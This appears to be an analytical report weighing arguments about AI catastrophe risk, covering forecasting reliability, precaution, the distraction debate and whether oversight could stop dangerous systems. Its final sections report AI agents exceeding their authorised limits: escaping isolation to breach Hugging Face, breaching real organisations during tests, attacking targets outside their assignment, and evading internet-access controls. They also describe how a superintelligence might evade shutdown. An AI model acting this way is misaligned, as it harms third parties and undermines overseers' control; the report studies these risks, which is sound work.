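A risk can be large even if no single person can do much about it. Kosonen therefore distinguishes the argument that a catastrophe is too unlikely to matter from the argument that a person's chance of preventing it is too small to matter. If a research grant lowered the risk in the worked example from 5% to 4.9999%, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. A donor with Buffon's threshold would ignore that chance, but the grant would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. If the effects of such grants added up, 50,000 of them would remove the danger entirely, but no donor would make one if they all used the threshold.

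Kosonen gives a similar example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth. Many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it, and if enough of them fire, one almost certainly will. A supporter of thresholds could reply that each operator should consider what all of them can achieve together. But then whether an operator should fire depends on whether other systems exist, even distant ones she cannot influence. Kosonen considers this a drawback of the reply. The people deciding whether to launch the programme in the worked example do not need this reply, since their choice changes the risk by the full five percentage points.

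Defenders of work on AI risk often compare it to politics. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, and complained that some of them were relying on Pascal's mugging. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes an earlier argument by Rob Wiblin, who puts the chance that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign will swing the election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Wiblin has never heard anyone dismiss campaigning because it has a low probability of a high payoff. This whole range is below Buffon's threshold, and the odds for the imaginary grant fall within it.

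Wiblin is right that people do not reject long odds as such, but campaigning differs from safety research. Many volunteers campaign out of loyalty or duty, and would do so even if they knew they would not change the result. Past election margins also give some idea of how often a few votes decide the result, while there is no such record for grants that aim to prevent extinction. One reader of the reply to Matthews thought Matthews's real point was that nobody has the evidence to tell whether a donation has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success or some other tiny chance.

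A grant could also do harm, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, as Matthews feared. Suppose a donor thinks that a grant has a 3 in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 2 in a million chance of causing it. On these estimates, the grant again reduces the risk by one in a million and saves 8,000 expected lives. But if the chance of harm were really 4 in a million, the same grant would result in a net loss of 8,000 expected lives.

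## Is the risk too speculative to weigh?

Many sceptics think nobody can justify any estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, large or small, just as a donor may be unable to tell whether a grant will save lives or cause deaths. They also think governments should not base decisions that affect everyone on such estimates.

### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a detailed version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They do not object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, so it needs a forecaster who can explain the probability. They know of three ways to convince a sceptic that a forecast is sound, and think all three fail for extinction by AI.

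One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no past cases, and the substitutes forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal thinks extrapolating from them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology, which is not what people are worried about.

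Another way to estimate a risk is to use a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to end farming. No comparable theory connects how a company trains an AI system with the chance that people lose control of it.

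The last way to defend an estimate is to point to the forecaster's record without explaining the number. This works for elections, but a good record on everyday events is poor evidence of skill with very rare ones. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart by one common scoring method and about a trillion by another. That assumes the two forecast different events; if both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough by the first method, which is still impractical. Someone with an excellent record could therefore be overstating a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing.

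The forecasters also disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

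### The forecasters' record since then

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasts make people accountable, because anyone can track who has been right about AI progress. Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

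| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result in an earlier series of forecasts he ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

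Experts have made the same mistake more recently. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, too few to read much into. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same ranking, with superforecasters and the public the most mistaken, experts less so, and the heads of AI companies slightly too optimistic.

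These results count against some of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. They had written that anyone who gives the estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. But the superforecasters did worse on questions about AI progress. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that now have answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology.

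The main argument survives, however. Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on existential risk. That is less surprising if one splits the risk into two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance that superintelligence arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does.

Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance of superintelligence at 10% and the chance that it would then lead to catastrophe at 1%, which makes the overall risk 0.1%. Events then persuade her that she greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress, and she raises the first number to 50%. Her estimate of the risk rises to 0.5%. Even if she became certain that superintelligence was coming, it would only reach 1%. To get to 20%, she would have to change her mind about what happens after superintelligence arrives, and AI's scores on mathematics tests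 can't settle that question.

### Why "unknown" does not mean zero

Even if the sceptics are right that the evidence supports no single probability of catastrophe (decision theorists call this deep uncertainty), we should not act as if the probability were zero. That would be a mistake because zero is also an estimate, and it is more extreme than almost any forecaster's.

We can use a range of 0.1% to 20% for the risk in the worked example. This roughly matches the estimates of two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together because they disagreed. The sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group at 20%.

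There are several rules for making a decision when the risk is known only as a range, here 0.1% to 20%. The midpoint rule is to treat every value in the range as equally likely and use the average, 10.05%. The worst-case rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised in 1989, is to judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. A third rule, based on an idea of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is to use a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With a quarter of the weight on the worst case, the risk is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 5.1%.

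| Rule | Risk | Expected deaths | Benefits needed to justify the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat "unknown" as zero | 0% | 0 | Any at all |
| Weighted mix | 5.1% | 406 million | 428 million lives |
| Midpoint | 10.05% | 804 million | 894 million lives |
| Worst case | 20% | 1.6 billion | 2 billion lives |

If success were worth a billion lives, the mix would allow the launch, the midpoint rule would narrowly allow it, and the worst-case rule would forbid it. All three would forbid the launch if success were worth 5 million lives and allow it if success were worth 3 billion. So some decisions depend on which rule is chosen, while others are the same under all three even though the probability is unknown.

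Each rule has faults. The midpoint depends on how one divides the range. Someone who thinks the risk is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 10% and 20%, and so on for every doubling, gets an average of 3.8% instead of 10.05%. The rules also reward exaggeration. If a campaigner claims that the risk is 90% and the range is widened to include his figure, the midpoint rises to about 45%. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who predicts, without evidence, an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, and nobody should widen a range to include that prediction.

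But lowering the bottom of the range from 0.1% to zero would only move the midpoint from 10.05% to 10%. To argue for a small probability, a sceptic has to show that the high figures are wrong by giving substantive reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely, and "nobody knows" is not such a reason. For aliens there is one, since decades of searching have found no sign of them.

Uncertainty about the risk is also a reason to study it before launching. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, success would save a billion lives, and failure would kill eight billion people. Launching now has an expected gain of about 96 million lives, the average of a 991 million gain if the risk is low and an 800 million loss if it is high. If people could learn from a study which risk is real, they could launch only if it was the low one, and the expected gain would rise to about 496 million. No real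 study would be that conclusive, but the example shows how a programme can have a positive expected value and still be worth postponing.

### Are the benefits any less speculative?

Forecasts of cures for all disease and explosive economic growth face the same three objections. Medicine has eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, so curing all of them would be unprecedented. Nobody has a tested theory of what superintelligence would do to an economy, and no forecaster has a record of predicting such things. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a future in which powerful AI goes well and admits that his picture is "unavoidably going to consist of guesses".

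The LEAP panel, whose figures for catastrophe appear earlier in this report, has also forecast the benefits of rapid AI progress. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, these include over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. It would be odd to accept these forecasts but reject the same panel's forecasts of catastrophe as too speculative.

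Forecasters disagree about growth too. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that in the fastest scenarios growth could reach levels last seen around the Second World War. But Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, notes that even in those scenarios only people in the AI industry expected more than 4% a year. An economy growing at 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, compared with less than three at the 30% a year that some enthusiasts imagine.

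AI already helps to design drugs, so modest medical benefits are less speculative than extinction. A sceptic could fairly count those benefits and leave out everything speculative on either side. But that would be a poor argument for the programme in the worked example, because existing AI systems already deliver those benefits, and the case for superintelligence depends on the speculative ones.

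### Who has to prove their case?

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions are costly and limit freedom. They still want governments to act, and favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that uncertainty should make them less sure of this claim too, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

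The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, which puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against the launch, and managers overruled them. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning either, and Price thinks that rough expert judgments are often all anyone has when a decision can't wait.

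Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many patients for heart attacks that they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price thinks about AI as a doctor would, and Narayanan and Kapoor think about it more as a judge would. Which approach is right depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In the worked example, a missed catastrophe costs 8 billion lives, and a false alarm that stops the programme for good costs the benefits, B. On expected value, people should stop the programme if the risk is greater than

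B ÷ (B + 8 billion).

The threshold is one in nine, as before, if success is worth a billion lives, and about 1.2% if it is worth 100 million. Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk of one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. His limit would be right by this formula, which counts only people now alive, only if success were worth about 800 lives.

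Price's principle is more convincing as a rule about when to investigate, since investigating sacrifices much less than stopping. Suppose a safety inspection would do as much harm through delay and expense as the loss of a million lives, but had a 50% chance of detecting a fatal flaw in time. The inspection would be worth doing if the risk were above 1 in 4,000. Price mainly criticises people who dismiss the danger without asking how sure they would have to be.

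### The precautionary principle

Governments sometimes deal with this kind of uncertainty through the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out treating a risk as zero just because it is speculative, but it doesn't settle how much to spend or give up to reduce the risk. Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

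The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including precaution. If regulators demand years of trials for a new medicine, they protect some patients from a dangerous drug but deprive others of a good one. Similarly, launching superintelligence might kill everyone, while delaying it might let people die of diseases it would have cured. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others. He still proposed a narrower version for catastrophes.

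The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a different answer in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He limited the principle to cases that meet four conditions, three of them from John Rawls. People should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that option guarantees, and face alternatives that could end in disaster. Gardiner's own condition was that the disasters must be realistic possibilities.

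If Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is right, AI meets the condition about probabilities. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because although a healthy, comfortable person may care little about what superintelligence could add, someone with an incurable cancer may care about it more than almost anything else. The realism condition excludes alien landings, but the two sides dispute whether it excludes an AI takeover. Gardiner's version is therefore a clear guide only for people who already think a takeover is realistic and can do without the benefits.

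Another defender, the philosopher Daniel Steel, tried to answer Sunstein's objection directly. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he required consistency, meaning that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass this test, he argued, people should choose those with the fewest harmful side effects.

A rule against any plausible threat to millions of lives forbids the launch but may also forbid a ten-year delay, in which case it fails Steel's test. A rule against any plausible threat to humanity's survival forbids the launch and allows the delay, unless the delay creates a similar threat. Precaution can therefore be coherent by Steel's test. But someone who thinks that millions of deaths from delay matter as much as a small chance of extinction will reject the second rule, and its consistency doesn't prove them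 wrong. Steel's preference for milder precautions does favour testing over a permanent ban, if testing would work.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics have a more practical complaint. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The worry is that attention to extinction comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms, for example through biased decisions or fake pornography. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

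1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public attention towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually did so by playing down the risks. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

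The second premise assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it may instead increase attention to the other, but they accept that some trade-offs are possible. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Their examples are suggestive but not systematic. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in AI development.

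Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that people should give catastrophe less attention. Any important subject takes some attention from others. To show that catastrophe gets too much, a critic has to compare what that attention achieves with what it would achieve elsewhere, and that requires some idea of how likely a catastrophe is. People who say that nobody can estimate the risk can't assume that it is too small to deserve the attention.

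Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about immediate ones. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in total. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

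The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the P value, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
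| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, but did not reliably make them less worried about immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment fits the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

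The experiments showed people five headlines in one sitting, which is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. A more serious limitation is that a person can rate two risks higher at the same time, whereas a government has to divide limited money and parliamentary time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, accepting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not as settling what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same funders and legislatures over several years and work out what they would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. Newsom's decisions show that one state could act on deepfakes while it argued about catastrophe, but not whether it would have done more without that argument.

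## Are there good grounds for thinking a catastrophe very unlikely?

Anyone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is very small, and not just unknown, needs reasons that concern AI and the people who build it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the possible reasons by asking how humanity might survive, and find four main ways:

- Capabilities level off because the science is too hard.
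- Society bans research that would make AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Some powerful systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect them and shut them down.

They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They look ahead a few thousand years, whereas the worked example covers ten.

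### Four barriers and their arithmetic

Humanity survives if any one of these barriers holds, so a catastrophe requires all four to fail. If f₁ to f₄ are the chances that each one fails, then

chance of catastrophe = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄.

| Chance that each barrier fails | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% |

The optimist in the first row and the pessimist in the last differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each barrier fails, which makes them differ by a factor of 6,561 on the chance that all four fail. Most people would not rate the barriers equally. Someone who thinks harmless goals are the most reliable barrier might put the four failure chances at 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which gives a 21.6% chance that all four fail.

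Cappelen and colleagues think each barrier has problems serious enough to make a 10% chance of failure unreasonably low, and they put the overall risk at 5% or more. Suppose you are 80% sure that capabilities will level off or that society will stop AI development in time. To keep the risk down to 5%, you also need to be 75% sure that, if neither happens, harmless goals or oversight would prevent a catastrophe.

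Each barrier's chance of failing should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier barriers have failed, because the failures may share a cause. Suppose there are four barriers, and competition between AI companies is equally likely to be fierce or mild. If it is fierce, each barrier has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is mild, each has a 10% chance. Each barrier's overall chance of failing is therefore 50%, and multiplying the four chances together gives about 6%. But the actual chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or about 33%. Once the first barrier has failed, competition is probably fierce, so the second fails with a probability of 82%, and the last two with 89% and 90%. One barrier's failure can also make another's less likely. If society never bans AI because AI systems have behaved well for decades, the absence of a ban is a good sign about their goals.

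The programme in the worked example produces a superintelligence, so the first two barriers have already failed. Its 5% risk could come from a 20% chance that the system has harmful goals and a 25% chance that oversight then fails. The two remaining barriers might not stop a terrorist group from using an obedient system to design a pathogen, so misuse needs a separate defence.

### Will capabilities level off?

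The most developed doubts concern an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Good described. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but sees little reason to expect it to quickly go far beyond it. In one of Bostrom's models, AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth like this rarely lasts. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would be infinite by 2026.

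Thorstad expects AI's progress to slow partly because researchers usually find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up for it with far more money and people.

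A single slow step can also hold up all the others. If nine-tenths of a program's running time were eliminated, the program would run only ten times faster. Better chips need mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build however clever the designer is. And in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

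The philosopher David Chalmers defends the idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer although his abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were plentiful, can't show that the pattern will continue. Bostrom relied partly on the claim that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, that effort was increasing.

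Bales and colleagues also want more evidence for Chalmers's claim but find it less outlandish than it sounds, because the proportional gains could take years of trial and error and need to continue only until AI is far beyond human level. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position. Its abstract describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but presents it as credible that self-improvement could change AI's capabilities enough to affect safety within a short time.

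Even without an explosion, capabilities may not level off before they become dangerous. AI could reach superintelligence slowly. It could also stop near human level and still be a threat. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of such systems controlling weapons and much of the economy. Slower progress would mainly help by giving people more time to strengthen the other barriers.

### What recent measurements show

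Tests from 2025 and 2026 show no sign of a plateau in AI capabilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts this figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put one of Anthropic's models at 16 hours or more and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours.

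Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR's is a candidate. But Epoch AI, another research group, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of capabilities had grown linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The two measures rate many of the same models, so whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the scale. Bales and colleagues raise the underlying problem that "twice as intelligent" may have no clear meaning.

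AI has also begun to do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used its own models to produce the second one.

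Outside evidence is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished papers to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Thorstad's argument about slow steps would predict that gap. The evidence therefore doesn't refute his doubts about an explosion, but it gives little reason to expect AI to stop improving soon.

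### Will slow adoption and resilience protect us?

AI could keep improving and still change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to unfold over decades. On catastrophic risks, Narayanan concludes in his slides for the work that "we have work to do but we're on track". A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, explains the three stages they distinguish: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most recent advances in generative AI are still inventions.

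*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an internet forum, objects that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first. Slow adoption is also a weak defence against catastrophe, because a group that wants to make a weapon can use AI before businesses such as law firms adopt it. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that slow diffusion supports their view about jobs, while their view about misuse depends on resilience.

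Resilience means spreading defences across society, so that an attack does limited damage even if the attacker has powerful AI. Laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, and hospitals could prepare for outbreaks. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and one leaked model could defeat it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that institutions should prepare to adapt quickly, since nobody can foresee all of AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor did not use the word "normal" to suggest that this would be easy.

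Resilience answers misuse better than any of the four barriers does, and it could be added as a fifth. But it works only if someone pays for it. The later essay warns that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures. Someone who cites resilience as a reason for a low estimate therefore has to show that governments have built the defences, or soon will.

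### Will society stop in time?

Some optimists think we are safe enough because people decide what to build. The psychologist Steven Pinker imagined a malevolent, all-powerful computer and advised, "don't build one." Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could wipe people out, and that people could intervene at each one.

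Past limits on technology give some reason for hope. Cappelen and colleagues note that the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, that nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build, and that strong taboos restrain human cloning. Training a large AI model also takes specialized chips that are scarce and very hard to make, so governments could enforce a ban partly by monitoring those chips.

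People would have to recognise the danger and act together to stop in time, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would do either. New models have shown abilities that were hard to predict, and their developers still understand little about how they work inside. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined it, though some companies did pause parts of their work in 2026. Each developer keeps the profits from its own systems but shares the danger with everyone else, so even developers who agree that AI is too risky may carry on.

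Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier routes to a ban. But small accidents may persuade few people, and an accident large enough to persuade everyone is less likely. Some harms never lead to a ban. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, and cars kill more than a million. A safety technique that prevents a moderate accident may also prevent the alarm that would have led people to prevent a worse one.

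### Will powerful systems have harmless goals?

Humanity could survive AI systems that don't share its values, as long as they have no reason to destroy people. A system whose sole goal was to solve problems in pure mathematics might have no such reason. Developers also choose a system's training material and tasks, so its goals will not be a random draw from all possible goals. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose argument Bales and colleagues discuss, thinks these constraints matter more than what is true of most conceivable goals. Eric Drexler argues that developers could build advanced AI without the kind of goals that might give it a reason to destroy people. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that a system with the kind of intelligence needed to threaten humanity would also reflect on its goals, and might give up a harmful one.

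Bales and colleagues reply to Müller and Cannon that intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity in the past without any such change of heart. Training does shape a system's goals, but it can give the system the wrong ones without anyone noticing. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters. Its behaviour looked right while the test resembled the training, but it kept collecting shields in places that had no monsters.

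Competition makes harmless goals less likely to last. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AI workers that help them beat their rivals, which brings those systems into conflict with some people from the start. A system that ignored humanity would be of no use to its developer, who would build another. Even the mathematical system would need computing power and electricity that people want for other things.

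Newer systems haven't been reliably better behaved, either. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports results from a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model. This counts against the hope that greater capability brings better behaviour by itself, though one simulated test can't show what goals a superintelligence would have.

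### Will people catch the systems that are dangerous?

Some of Richards and colleagues' checkpoints come after superintelligence exists. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and network cables, so they argue that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce oxygen. It could do without people only if everything from mining to chip-making were automated, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. They also think governments could refuse to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although he was thinking mainly of misuse.

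Swoboda and colleagues reply that this underestimates how much better than people a superintelligence would be at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, break into computer systems, and keep copies of itself in many places. Banks and power grids might also come to depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

This reply assumes a lot, since skill at planning doesn't by itself produce a working chip factory. For some years, an AI that killed everyone might well destroy its own supplies. But dependence protects people's lives better than their freedom. Farmers depend on their cows, so they keep them alive, but they also keep them under control. An AI system that needed human workers could still disempower them permanently, which would also be a catastrophe. Dependence also doesn't restrain a system that plans badly, or a person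 who uses AI to make a weapon.

Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight because small risks add up. Human supervisors make mistakes and off switches can fail. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure over a thousand years is 63%. Over ten years it is only 1%, so this argument is much weaker against the programme in the worked example than against hopes for the distant future. Cappelen and colleagues also expect periods when safety methods lag behind new capabilities, and one could come within the decade.

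Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct another argument, that AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, when people are careless, ignorant or malicious. We already have reason to correct those faults, the argument goes, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues object that the claim is trivially true if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, and that people may need to study takeovers to learn which mistakes matter most. The argument also gives no reason to think a catastrophe unlikely, because the risk would still depend on how often people are careless.

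### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well a large group of AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed similar breaches at the end of July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during incorrectly set up tests dating back to April.

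These cases support the checkpoints argument in one respect, because people noticed the problems and acted. OpenAI contained the agents. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company held back a product because of how it behaved, as Richards and colleagues would hope.

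The timing is less reassuring. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training, although OpenAI had strengthened its controls over the summer. A checkpoint is useful only if people reach it while they can still repair the damage. A week's delay is tolerable after a computer break-in but could be disastrous after the release of a pathogen.

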